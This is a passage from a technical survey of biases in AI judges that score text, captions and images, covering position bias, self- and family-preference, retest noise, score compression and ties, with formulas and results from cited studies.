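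Ties from position bias can therefore change the result of a whole batch. Suppose A wins five comparisons, B wins three, and the judge's verdict changes with the order in the other seven. A has won 62.5% of the decided comparisons, but counting each tie as half a win makes its win rate (5 + 3.5)/15, or 57%. The batch then counts as a tie, so the two ratings move closer together.

People who checked 150 of the prompt-matching comparisons gave the same verdict as the judge, ties included, in 84.7% of cases. This agreement supports the combined verdicts, but it does not show how many of the ties came from position bias.

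### Averaging probabilities

A judge's verdict doesn't show how close the decision was. In the logistic example with sampling switched off, the judge picks whichever candidate comes first, so the verdicts from the two orders cancel out. The judge's probabilities still favour A. It gives A a 73% probability when A comes first and 35% when B comes first, which averages to 54%, so A wins.

Let p₁(A, B) be the probability that the judge picks the first candidate when it sees A and then B. The averaged probability for A is

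$$\bar{p}(A) = \frac{1}{2}\left[p_1(A, B) + 1 - p_1(B, A)\right]$$

For a logistic judge with a fixed bonus, this is above one half exactly when the judge rates A higher, however large the bonus. The method needs the judge's probabilities, or at least a probability given in its reply. Real judges also have biases that a fixed bonus does not capture, so the gain has to be measured. The best recent measurements come from judges of text answers and may not hold for images.

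*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to JEV, a commercial text judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict but no explanation. On 1,850 pairs of text answers, averaging raised accuracy from 89.89% to 90.65%, a gain of 0.76 points (95% interval 0.00 to 1.57). On the 1,610 pairs held out for a separate test, the gain was 0.6 points and not statistically significant.

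Averaging over both orders could improve accuracy only a little, because JEV changed its verdict on just 95 of the 1,850 pairs when the order was swapped. Averaging cannot change the winner when both orders agree, so the whole improvement came from those 95. The published figures imply that averaging settled about 56 of them correctly, which is only slightly better than guessing. Settling all 95 correctly would have brought accuracy to nearly 93%.

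Averaging did not help with four candidates instead of two. Li and colleagues queried JEV on 100 prompts in four rotations, so that each answer appeared once in every position. Accuracy was 72% for the individual rotations and 70% for their average, which required four times as many queries.

Averaging the two orders made some judges' confidence more reliable. Li and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen error had lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct verdict. Averaging raised this figure from 0.817 to 0.905 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.692 to 0.833 for Qwen3.5-27B, but JEV's barely changed, from 0.863 to 0.858. The two general models often changed their verdict when the order was swapped, despite stating high confidence, so a single query gave little warning that order mattered.

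JEV rarely changed a confident verdict. It judged 1,293 of the pairs with a confidence of at least 0.9 in the first order, and only three of these verdicts changed after the swap. Re-querying just the other 557 pairs would have caught 92 of the 95 changes with 30% more queries instead of 100% more. The same shortcut would miss 70% of Qwen3.5-27B's changes, because they came at a confidence of 0.9 or higher. Testing a sample of confidently judged pairs in both orders first would show whether the shortcut suits a particular image judge.

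The gain can be much larger for a weak judge. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared averaging the probabilities from both orders before taking a verdict with combining a separate verdict from each order. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small text model, which wrote out its reasoning and could prefer either response or call them equal. On the text benchmark RewardBench, averaging first raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%. The two methods give the same result when the orders agree, so the improvement came from pairs on which they conflicted. The size of each preference therefore carried useful information even though the judge had strong position bias.

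Part of the difference depends on the answer format. When Llama had to name a winner, averaging first raised accuracy by only about five points, from 68.9% to 74.2%. For the stronger GPT-4o, answering without written reasoning, the gain was 0.8 points, from 89.7% to 90.5%, which is close to the result for JEV. Image judges with high reversal rates may be more like Llama than JEV, in which case averaging would help them more, but this would need to be tested.

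Keeping the averaged probability is also better than rounding it to a winner. When Wang and colleagues rounded, Llama's accuracy improved but its mean squared error worsened from 0.240 to 0.265, because rounding turns a 54% preference into a certainty.

### Training on swapped pairs

Combining verdicts leaves the judge unchanged. A developer training a judge can instead add a second copy of every training pair, with the candidates swapped and the correct letter changed to match. The better candidate then appears in each position exactly half the time, so the judge cannot do well by favouring one position. Randomising the order once per pair gives the same balance on average without doubling the training data, but each pair then appears in only one order.

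The logistic judge shows why this should work. Suppose training penalises the judge by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, as is common. If A is the better candidate, the total penalty for the two copies is

$$-\ln \sigma(d + b) - \ln \sigma(d - b)$$

For any fixed d, the penalty is smallest when b = 0. With d = 0.2, it is 1.20 without a bonus and 1.35 with a bonus of 0.8. If the training set contained only copies with A first, a larger bonus would always lower the penalty, so training would encourage the bias.

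A real judge may still not keep this balance on new kinds of images, and swapped training pairs do not correct the uneven attention to earlier and later images that causal attention can produce. Huang and colleagues leave a systematic test of remedies to future work. To test whether swapped pairs help, a developer would need to compare the judge's reversal rates on unseen pairs before and after training, and also check its accuracy.

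## Whether judges favour outputs from their own model family

A tester can swap the order of two candidates but can't change which model wrote a caption without changing the caption. Any test for self-preference therefore has to account for the simpler explanation that a judge rates its own output highly because the output is good.

Raw win rates can even make a judge that underrates its own answers look biased towards them. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two text models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, each compare Qwen's answers with Llama's. Qwen picked its own answers 52.3% of the time and Llama picked Qwen's 50.0% of the time, so Qwen seems to mildly prefer its own. But a panel of three other models picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. By that standard, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers and Llama overrated its own.

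### A two-by-two example

Suppose two models each describe the same pictures and then score both sets of descriptions:

| | Model A's output | Model B's output |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Judge B | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Each judge ranks its own output first. To separate preference from quality, let each score be the sum of the output's quality q, the judge's leniency s, and a premium p that the judge adds only to its own output. Judge A then rates A's output above B's by

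$$(q_A + s_A + p_A) - (q_B + s_A) = q_A - q_B + p_A = 1.0$$

For judge B, the same gap is

$$(q_A + s_B) - (q_B + s_B + p_B) = q_A - q_B - p_B = -0.2$$

Leniency cancels in each line. Subtracting the second line from the first also removes the difference in quality and leaves p_A + p_B = 1.2, so the average premium judges give their own outputs is 0.6 points.

The calculation doesn't show how the 1.2 points divide between the judges. Judge A could have a premium of 1.2 and judge B none, or the reverse. It also assumes that both judges use the scale in the same way. Suppose neither judge has a premium, and A's output deserves 8 and B's deserves 6. Judge A gives those scores, but judge B compresses the scale and gives 7.5 and 6.5. The difference of differences is then 2 − 1 = 1, which looks like an average premium of half a point. If A and B are related models that favour each other as well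 as themselves, the calculation underestimates the premium, because each judge also scores the other's output too high.

A positive premium can also come from a judge's taste in style. A judge that likes long descriptions and also writes them will overrate its own output, even if it gives the same credit to long descriptions by other models. Hiding the author's identity would not help, because the cause is a preference for length.

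### Four ways to allow for quality

The two-by-two calculation extends to any number of models if each of them judges the outputs of all the others. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, applied this crossed design to data from an earlier study by Laurito and colleagues. Five language models had described the same products, research papers and films, and the same five had then chosen between a model's description and a human's. Żatuchin modelled the share of choices in which judge j picked the text of generator i as

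$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i = j] + e_{ij}$$

Here μ is the overall level, a_i is how highly all judges rate generator i's text, b_j is how highly judge j rates model-written text in general, and e_ij is the unexplained remainder. The bracket is 1 when the judge and the generator are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ is the average extra rating that judges give their own text. To test whether chance could produce the observed γ, Żatuchin reassigned the judges' identities in all 120 possible ways and counted how often the result was at least as large.

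The number of models limits this kind of study more than the number of queries. The pooled premium looked highly significant when Żatuchin treated the 21,828 choices as the unit of analysis, but the cells of the matrix varied about four times as much as random sampling would predict. A judge may favour a particular generator's text for reasons unrelated to authorship, and more queries won't average that out.

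Regression allows for quality by using human scores. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators scored 5,364 text answers from nine models, and the same nine models judged them. The researchers explained each judge's score S̃ by

$$\tilde{S} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j \cdot \text{own} + \lambda_F \cdot \text{family} + \eta_d + \varepsilon$$

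where S is the human score, δ_j is the judge's leniency and β_j is how closely it follows the human scores. "Own" is 1 for the judge's own answers, and "family" is 1 for answers by its relatives. The remaining terms are an overall constant α, an adjustment η_d for the criterion and an error ε. Unlike the average premium in a crossed design, this gives a separate estimate γ_j for each judge.

The weakness of this method is noise in the human scores. Suppose a judge has no self-preference and its answers are one point better than the rest. If noise halves the estimated slope β_j, the regression explains only half of that point by quality and attributes the other half to authorship. Strong models would then appear to favour themselves and weak ones to disfavour themselves. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences in quality can inflate their estimates. When they removed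 the two weakest models, the bias estimates shrank slightly but remained significant for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to compare only answers of about equal quality. Twenty text models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers on a ten-point scale. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were at most 0.25 points apart. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers calculated how often a model chose its own answer both times, then subtracted a baseline taken from pairs in which both answers came from other models.

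Noise is a problem here too, because the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, about twice the permitted gap. If one model's answers usually deserve a 9 and another's a 7, and noisy scoring gives an answer from each an 8, the first model's answer is probably still better. However, experts mostly agreed with the matching. Three of them grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, and their grouping agreed with the automatic one on 79.8% of pairs, even though the sample was chosen to be difficult.

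The baseline adjusts for how consistent the judge is. Yang and colleagues write that it also removes preferences about style, but its definition doesn't support this. Each pair of other models' answers enters the baseline twice, once with each answer as the target, so the baseline equals half the share of those pairs on which the judge names the same winner in both orders. A judge that likes long answers and writes long answers would still score as self-preferring.

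The fourth design compares a judge with people and with unrelated judges. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of text answers in seven languages. For each judge and related generator, they calculated how much more often the judge favoured the generator than people did, then subtracted the same excess for six control judges from other families. If the related judge and the controls give valid verdicts on the same pairs, the human verdicts cancel out, leaving how much more the related judge favours the generator than the controls do. The design therefore resembles the two-by-two table, with the controls as judge B.

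Chen, Wang and colleagues used a simpler version, in which they subtracted the win rate given by their panel of three models from the judge's own. With δ as the quality gap, b as the judge's bonus for itself and σ as the same logistic function as in the slot-bonus model, this excess is

$$\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)$$

The same bonus produces a smaller excess when one model wins nearly every comparison. The reasoning model QwQ-32B gave its own answers a win rate of 93.0%, compared with 92.4% from the panel. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave its own 53.8%, compared with 49.0%. The DeepSeek model's excess is eight times QwQ's in percentage points. Applying the formula to the average win rates gives bonuses of about 0.19 for the DeepSeek model and 0.09 for QwQ, a ratio of about two.

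Poor judgement can also look like self-preference in this design. According to the panel, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B won 34% of its comparisons with the 70B version. If the smaller model judged those pairs at random, it would pick its own answer 50% of the time and seem to favour itself by 16 points. This may explain much of the 41.7-point excess the researchers found for Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with only 2.1 points for the 14B version. Yang and colleagues guarded against the problem by first checking whether each judge could pick the better answer when the difference was large.

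### Captions

The most extensive test of multimodal judges is Philautia-Eval, which Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) presented in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*. It tests twelve models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open models with 4 to 28 billion parameters. Each model wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs, which produced 54,000 captions. Every model then scored every caption from 0 to 100, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, which produced 1,296,000 scores.

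The researchers averaged the scores for each combination of judge and generator, which gave a 12-by-12 table in each setting. They then standardized the table twice. First, they subtracted each judge's mean across generators and divided by its standard deviation, which removes differences in leniency and in how widely judges spread their scores. Leniency varied widely, with DeepSeek-VL2 giving an average of 82 points and Molmo 49. They then did the same for each generator across the judges, which removes differences in overall caption quality. The resulting own-output score is the number of standard deviations by which a judge's rating of its own captions exceeds the average that all twelve judges gave them.

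| Model | Own-output score with references | Own-output score without references |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B | 2.16 | 1.09 |
| Eagle2-9B | 1.52 | 1.05 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.37 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.19 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
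| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |

The twelfth model, Phi-3.5-Vision, scored 1.26 without references, and its score with references was also positive. If authorship made no difference, each score would be about as likely to be negative as positive, and all twelve would be positive roughly once in 4,000 tries. Those odds are only a rough guide because the entries aren't fully independent, but the twelve positive scores are good evidence that these models tend to overrate their own captions relative to other judges.

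The ordering of the models is much less reliable. When the references were removed, Molmo fell from third to last among the eleven models in the table, while DeepSeek-VL2 rose from eighth to second. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.2. Without references, GPT-4o was in the middle of a closely spaced group, so its low score with references doesn't establish that it is an unusually fair judge.

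It is also hard to tell the size of the effect from the standardized scores. Twelve numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 can't include one above √11, or about 3.3, and that maximum occurs when the other eleven are identical. Suppose eleven judges all give a generator's captions a score of 0.10 after the first standardization. The final own-output score is then 3.3 whether the generator's own judge gives them 0.12 or 1.10, although the gap between its score and the others is fifty times larger in the second case. InternVL's 3.02 means that the score it gave its own captions stood out clearly from the other judges' scores, but the actual difference may have been small.

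An outlier elsewhere in the row can have the opposite effect. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL's captions so low that its entry was −3.25, the lowest in the table. This widened the spread of scores for those captions and made Qwen's own rating of them look less unusual. When Koyama and colleagues left LLaVA-1.5 out, Qwen's own-output score rose from 0.49 to 0.93.

Gemini gave its own captions an average of 80 points, while GPT-4o gave the same captions 69. Some of that 11-point gap may be because Gemini is a more lenient judge. Gemini's average across all captions was about 76, so it scored its own about 4 points higher than average, but part of that difference may be because its captions were better. These gaps therefore give only a rough idea of the size of Gemini's self-preference and are not estimates of it.

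The table also contains evidence of family preference. Four of the models (Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision) are built on Qwen language models, though different teams developed them. Of the twelve scores that these models gave each other's captions, nine were positive. If the signs were random, nine or more would be positive about 7% of the time, so this alone is weak evidence. Koyama and colleagues also counted the positive scores in every possible group of four models and found that only one other total was higher. Several groups could share the same total, though, so this result is only suggestive.

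These findings all concern one-sentence captions. Longer answers can reveal more of a model's habits, and they may contain reasoning that a judge can check. Koyama and colleagues caution that their results don't directly carry over to other tasks, such as answering questions about images. They also built an ensemble of judges to reduce the bias.

### Disagreement among text studies

No study of text judges in 2025 or 2026 with a comparable range of models has found such a uniform result. The table summarizes four that measured the effect in different ways.

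| Study | Judges | A judge's own answers | Answers by related models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | 9 | Overrated by GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, underrated by Llama 3 8B | Overrated within the GPT and Claude families |
| Yang and colleagues | 20 | Overrated by 8 judges, underrated by 9, near zero for 3 | Not measured |
| Żatuchin | 5 | Average premium of 1.9 points, not significant | Slightly negative for the one related pair |
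| Mikhailov and colleagues | 6 with related generators | +10.0 points for one judge, −3.2 for another | Positive for 8 of 10 combinations |

The 20 judges differed widely in how often they favoured their own answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both orders for 74.1% of equal-quality pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for only 19.3%, with a baseline of 42.2%. The baseline is half the rate at which a judge names the same winner in both orders on other models' pairs, so that rate was about 85% for both judges. If Claude was about as consistent on pairs that included its own answer, it must usually have preferred the other answer.

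Some of the remaining scores are harder to interpret. Llama-3.2-3B had a self-preference of almost exactly zero, but its baseline was 0.7%, which means it gave a consistent verdict on only about 1.4% of other models' pairs and had no stable preference to measure. DeepSeek-R1 was consistent on about 21% of other models' pairs, but it chose its own answer in both orders on only 0.8% of the pairs that included one. This counts as a negative self-preference, but the same result could arise if its verdicts were inconsistent more often when its own answer was present. Reporting how often each judge chose the other answer in both orders would show which explanation is correct.

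The design has a conflict of interest because Google makes both Gemini, which helped decide which answers were equal, and Gemma, which was tested. If Gemini overrated Gemma's answers, it would have matched them with better answers. Gemma would then have been less likely to choose its own, so this bias can't explain why both Gemma models showed positive self-preference.

Żatuchin's result limits how large an own-model premium could be in that setting. The pooled estimate is 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. A true premium of 5 points would have produced a significant result 97% of the time, but the study couldn't reliably detect one below about 3.4 points. All five judges favoured model-written text, choosing GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77 to 95% of the time, whereas people did so 36% of the time. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin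 runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, an interest the paper discloses.

Position bias could hide a judge's preference for its own text in such data. Llama 3.1 70B decided 72% of comparisons involving its own product descriptions by position, compared with 26% for other models' descriptions. This lowered its apparent preference for its own text from 83% to 63%. Mixtral's position bias raised its apparent preference for its own text. When Żatuchin removed the comparisons decided by position, both judges rated their own descriptions about as highly as those of other models.

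The family effects in *PRIMEAPE* were larger. Nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with answers from itself or a related model showed an excess of 5.2 to 11.0 points. The largest was for GPT-5 judging answers by GPT-4, a model from 2023. But developer alone doesn't predict the result, since GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points and disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0. Żatuchin cites two other studies from 2026 that excluded the judges' own answers. Judges favoured related models by 3.4 to 8.4 points in one and by 6.6 and 11.5 points in the other.

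Spiliopoulou and colleagues found self-preference effects of around 0.02 on a scale where most of the average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. The difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also only about 0.02, so even a small self-preference effect can reverse a ranking when the leading models are this close.

Part of the disagreement with Philautia-Eval is about the standard of comparison. Philautia-Eval gives a judge a positive score if it rates its own captions higher than other judges do, even if it rates them as poor. Yang and colleagues did not compare a judge's choices with other judges' choices on the same pairs. If nearly every judge would have rejected Claude's answers in those pairs, Claude's negative score would reflect a shared preference, and Claude might still have favoured its own answers more than the other judges did. Running all 20 judges on all the pairs would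 test this.

In another study that Żatuchin cites, most of the preference that strong judges showed for their own answers on verifiable tasks was justified, because those answers were correct. Together, the text studies don't support a general rule that models favour themselves. The evidence for family preference is somewhat stronger, but it varies between models and comes from a few families.

### Why a judge might favour a relative

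The most common explanation for self-preference is that judges favour familiar wording. A language model usually assigns a high probability to its own text, because it generates text by choosing likely words. If it also gives higher scores to likely text, it will overrate its own outputs even without recognizing them. Żatuchin reports that Wataoka and colleagues found this pattern: judges gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, regardless of who had written it. A judge would also overrate the outputs of a related model that assigns similar probabilities.

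Rewriting experiments give this explanation some support. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style before the judges compared them. Self-preference fell from 3.3 to 1.4 points for the base version of Llama-3.1-70B and from 18.7 to 7.2 for the 8B version. They checked that the rewriting changed the content very little. But if a stronger model improved the weaker model's answers more, the panel's win rates would move closer to 50%, and part of the smaller model's excess would disappear for the same reason as with the coin-tossing judge.

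Shared training data could lead models with different components to prefer similar outputs. Without references, LLaVA-1.5 gave relatively high scores to two of its successors, LLaVA-NeXT (1.40) and LLaVA-OneVision (1.30). LLaVA-NeXT reuses LLaVA-1.5's training data and its connector, the component that passes information from the image encoder to the language model. LLaVA-OneVision has a different language model and image encoder, but its training data included descriptions written by a version of LLaVA-NeXT. The link between LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision is therefore probably due more to data than to shared components, although the evidence is only one judge's scores for one model.

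An experiment on text suggests the same thing. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained a pair of models on the same data, and self-preference fell in both. This would be expected if the training made the models' answers and standards more alike, since each model would then rate its own answers and the other's more similarly.

The Qwen-based models provide the best evidence that shared components explain the preference, because their language models are related but their image encoders differ. However, nobody has changed one component while keeping the rest the same, so overlapping training data can't be ruled out as the cause. Koyama and colleagues also found a strong mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which have different developers. They could not identify the cause because OpenAI doesn't disclose GPT-4o's design or training data.

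Shared errors in reading images could also lead judges to favour outputs from their own model family. Koyama and colleagues describe a photograph in which Gemini mistook pieces of wood for beehives and described a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most judges gave the caption a below-average score, but Gemini gave it 100 out of 100. A model that misreads a picture when it writes the caption may misread it in the same way when it judges the caption, and so accept the mistake as correct even if the wording has no effect. Related models could make the same errors, particularly if they have the same image encoder.

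These explanations suggest different remedies. Rewriting every caption in a neutral style would reduce an effect of wording but would not remove the imaginary beekeeper. A judge with a different image encoder might detect the error but still favour familiar phrases. Separating the two effects would require captions whose style and accuracy vary independently, such as a correct and an incorrect version of each caption in every model's style.

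### When the candidates are images

Familiar wording can't directly explain why a judge would prefer an image made by a separate generator. A typical judge takes in images but produces only text. It assigns probabilities to words but not to images, so an image can't seem familiar to it by having a high probability. If the same company trained an image generator with its own weights, the two models may share little beyond a brand name.

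Wording may still have an indirect effect. Many image services use a language model to expand the user's request before the generator sees it. For "a birthday party", the language model might add balloons, warm light and a three-tier cake. A judge based on the same language model could give higher scores to images with those details. Developers also train image generators on captions written by multimodal models, and may use such models to select training images. In both cases, the generator could learn to produce images that a judge based on the same model scores highly.

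A judge may also inherit preferences from another developer's model, as Luo and colleagues' editing judge may have done from GPT-4.1. A list of models by developer would not show this relationship.

The answer could be different for a model that generates both text and pictures. Some of these models generate a picture as a series of tokens, as they do text, and assign a probability to each one. If the model also reads pictures through the same tokens, its own pictures could be unusually predictable to it. This is less plausible for the many combined models that use different representations for reading and generating pictures, or pass the generation to a separate component. Even with a single representation, testers would have to show that the judge gives higher scores to more predictable pictures, as Wataoka and colleagues did for text.

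Image judges could also miss errors because they share the generator's blind spots. If a model that both generates and judges images has learned the wrong position for a trumpet's valves, it may draw them there and then approve the result. This seems more likely when the same weights do both jobs, but no one appears to have tested it.

A judge can react to the name of the model that made an image without seeing anything familiar in the image, so the effect of names is a separate question. In EditJudgeBias, naming the model that produced an edit raised scores slightly in some cases and lowered them slightly in others. A name effect would be evidence of family preference only if it were more positive for the judge's own developer than for others. Żatuchin cites a study by Chae and colleagues which found that simply labelling a text answer as the judge's own can change its score. Benchmarks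 can avoid name effects by leaving out the names and cropping any visible logos.

Some benchmarks use a judge to grade generators from the same developer. UniGenBench, a test of text-to-image models published with the training method Pref-GRPO, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade models that include Google's own generators. With a single judge, a high score for a Google model could reflect quality, family preference or both. To begin to separate the two, the two-by-two calculation would need grades for the same images from at least one judge outside Google.

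The text benchmark *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has a similar arrangement. It tests how seven models respond to prompts that involve risks to children. Claude Opus 4.6 has 70% of the weight in its panel of three judges, and Claude Fable 5 had the lowest failure rate, at 2.3%. Claude Fable 5 may simply have given safer answers, and the researchers chose the weights to match human verdicts, so this result isn't evidence of bias. They also collected 1,021 human labels on responses from five models. Comparing the panel's verdicts with human labels on both Claude and other models' responses could show whether the panel is more lenient than people towards Claude in particular.

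No published study appears to have had several judges each assess images from all of their developers' generators, and estimated how much judges favour their own developer's images. Philautia-Eval could be adapted for this. The test would use one judge and one image generator from each of several developers. Every generator would draw the same prompts, and every judge would compare each picture with a common reference picture for that prompt, in both orders. The testers would save all images in the same format and size, and remove logos and any data that identifies the generator. They could then fit Żatuchin's equation to the share of comparisons that each generator wins under each judge, with γ measuring how much judges favour their own developer's generator.

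According to Żatuchin's power calculations, a study with eight judges, eight generators and 200 comparisons per judge-generator pair would detect a premium of 5 percentage points about 86% of the time, if image judges are about as noisy as the text judges were. This requires 100 prompts, 800 generated images and 12,800 queries. With only five developers, the chance falls to 66%, and more queries help only a little. Adding generators or judges would help more, including some from developers that contribute only one or the other.

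Human ratings of the same pictures would help show which judges produce a premium, because γ is only an average. Repeated queries would measure retest noise. The testers should also record features such as saturation, sharpness and composition, since a judge may favour its own family's pictures only because they happen to have a style it rates highly.

A second part of the experiment could test what causes any self-preference. Each language model would expand every prompt, and each generator would draw all the expanded versions. If a judge preferred pictures from prompts that its own language model had expanded, whichever generator drew them, the cause would be the content of the prompts. If it preferred one generator's pictures, whichever model had expanded the prompts, the cause would be the way that generator draws. Including developers that offer both a combined model and a separate generator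 would show whether drawing with the judge's own weights makes a difference.

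## Unstable and compressed numeric scores

Scoring candidates separately avoids position bias, but numeric scores have other faults. The table gives an example of each on a ten-point scale.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Retest noise | An image gets a 6, then an 8 when the tester repeats the query |
| Score compression | Images that people would rate 3, 6 and 9 get average scores of 6.8, 7.0 and 7.2 |
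| Exact ties | Four images of clearly different quality all get a 7 |
| Different use of the scale | One judge gives a good image 9 and a poor one 4, while another gives them 7 and 6 |

Compression alone does not change the ranking, since three images scored 6.8, 7.0 and 7.2 are still in the right order. It causes problems when the scores are also unstable or coarse. If repeated queries move a score by a whole point, a gap of 0.2 is too small to detect reliably, and if the judge can only answer in whole numbers, all three images get a 7. The spread of a judge's scores therefore matters only relative to its noise and the step size of its scale.

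### Repeating the same query

Huang and colleagues calculated the noise floors in EditJudgeBias from the 200 queries they repeated with each judge. They took the absolute difference between the two ratings of each edit. To account for sampling variation, they resampled the 200 differences with replacement 2,000 times and averaged each resample. The noise floor is the 20th percentile of these averages, so it is slightly below the average of the original differences. The table gives the floors in points on the ten-point scale.

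| Judge | Instruction adherence | Editing quality | Detail preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.5-flash | 1.37 | 1.30 | 1.51 |
| gpt-5.5 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.91 |
| VIEScore (GPT-4o) | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| kimi-k2.5 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| qwen3.5-plus | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

Setting the sampling temperature to zero doesn't remove the noise. One likely cause is that tiny numerical differences between runs can lead a model to reason differently and give a different score. The noise floors are also approximate. Re-saving the image as a high-quality JPEG moved gpt-5.5's instruction-adherence ratings by only 0.62 points, less than repeating the identical query did, so a difference of a few tenths between two floors doesn't mean much.

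A floor of 1.37 makes a half-point difference between two images nearly meaningless if each was scored once. Suppose a judge would rate image X half a point above image Y on average over many queries. If the noise follows a bell curve, and D is the average change on a repeat, the probability that a single pair of ratings puts X ahead is about

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.5}{D\sqrt{\pi/2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 61% for gemini-3.5-flash and 67% for gpt-5.5, compared with 50% for a coin toss. To get the order right 95% of the time, a tester would have to average about 32 queries per image for Gemini and 15 for gpt-5.5.

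The bell curve fits kimi-k2.5 poorly because its ratings are whole numbers and rarely change. A judge would have a floor of 0.2 if it repeated its rating four times out of five and otherwise changed it by one point. If such a judge gave Y a 7 every time and X a 7 or an 8 equally often, X would win half the comparisons and tie the rest.

The same half-point difference is convincing when it is between two image generators' average scores, because with 1,000 prompts and one query per image, even Gemini's noise would shift it by only about 0.05 points.

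Kimi-k2.5 has a low floor, but its ratings still vary between edits. When the researchers put a small sticker on the edited image, its instruction-adherence rating fell by 0.99 points on average, about five times its floor. Gemini's fell by 0.71, about half its floor. A fair comparison of noise would divide each judge's floor by the spread of its ratings across edits of different quality.

### Narrow bands and exact ties

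Developers who use judges as rewards have run into compressed and tied scores. *Stable-Layers* (Rowles, Boss and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that splits a picture into editable layers, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The judge saw one result at a time and rated it from 0 to 5 on five criteria, such as whether each layer held one complete object. Although the total could take any of 26 values and the prompt described what deserved a 0 and a 5 on each criterion, the scores tended to fall in a narrow band.

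Rowles and colleagues give no figure for the width of that band. Several attempts at one picture are often similar, so similar scores may be correct. Their training runs give better evidence that the judge missed real differences. Blank and hazy layers became rarer at roughly the same rate whether or not the judge also rescored the candidates side by side, but the quality of the background layer was better with rescoring. Scoring the candidates separately seems to have detected gross failures but missed finer differences.

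Their prompt included an instruction not to give every sample the same score. This could not have helped when samples were scored separately, because the judge saw only one sample at a time and could not know what scores the others had received.

In *PromptEcho*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-32B to write a score for each image that a generator had made from the same prompt. It frequently gave all the images exactly the same score, though they don't say how often. A judge can easily do this even if it has some sensitivity to differences between images. Their training groups had eight images, so if a judge gave its usual score to each image independently with a probability of 0.9, all eight would get that score 43% of the time.

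The best-measured tie rates come from judging text. Wang and colleagues had judges score the two answers in each RewardBench pair separately, from 1 to 9, and used the most likely score for each answer. GPT-4o gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35%, although people had marked one answer in every pair as better.

A finer scale, from 1 to 99, reduced ties for only one of the two judges. Llama's tie rate fell to 24%, while GPT-4o's rose to 20%. If both judges had spread their scores evenly over the 99 values, about 1% of pairs would have tied. They may instead have used a few scores repeatedly, as people do when they rate things 70, 75 or 80 out of 100.

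### One scale and several judges

A score of 80 from one judge may mean something quite different from an 80 from another. In Philautia-Eval, judges' average scores for the same captions ranged from 49 to 82. With judges that far apart, a rule that kept every caption scoring above 70 would discard most captions under one judge and few under another.

Judges also differ in how much the same change lowers their ratings. In EditJudgeBias, adding the sticker lowered the average rating for detail preservation by 1.71 points under gpt-5.5 and by 0.45 under VIEScore. VIEScore may be less sensitive to the sticker, or it may use a narrower part of the scale for everything. The average drop from one sticker isn't enough to tell which.

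Replacing a judge with a newer version can have the same effect. Rowles and colleagues warn that the distribution of scores is likely to drift between versions of the model they used, and recommend recalibrating the rubric's descriptions after any change. Developers may not know when the version has changed. Huang and colleagues, for example, reached their judges through a relay service that didn't identify the exact version behind each model name.

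Standardizing each judge's scores, as Koyama and colleagues did for captions, corrects only for differences in leniency and spread. It can't separate candidates that received identical scores, and it won't align two judges if one distinguishes well among poor images and the other among good ones.

### Reading the score from the probabilities

A judge that writes "7" may have been close to writing "8". The model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and the written score keeps only the winner. An expected score uses the rest. At the point where the score would appear, the tester reads the probability of each permitted score, rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1, multiplies each score by its probability and adds the results:

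$$\mathbb{E}[s] = \sum_{s} s\, p(s)$$

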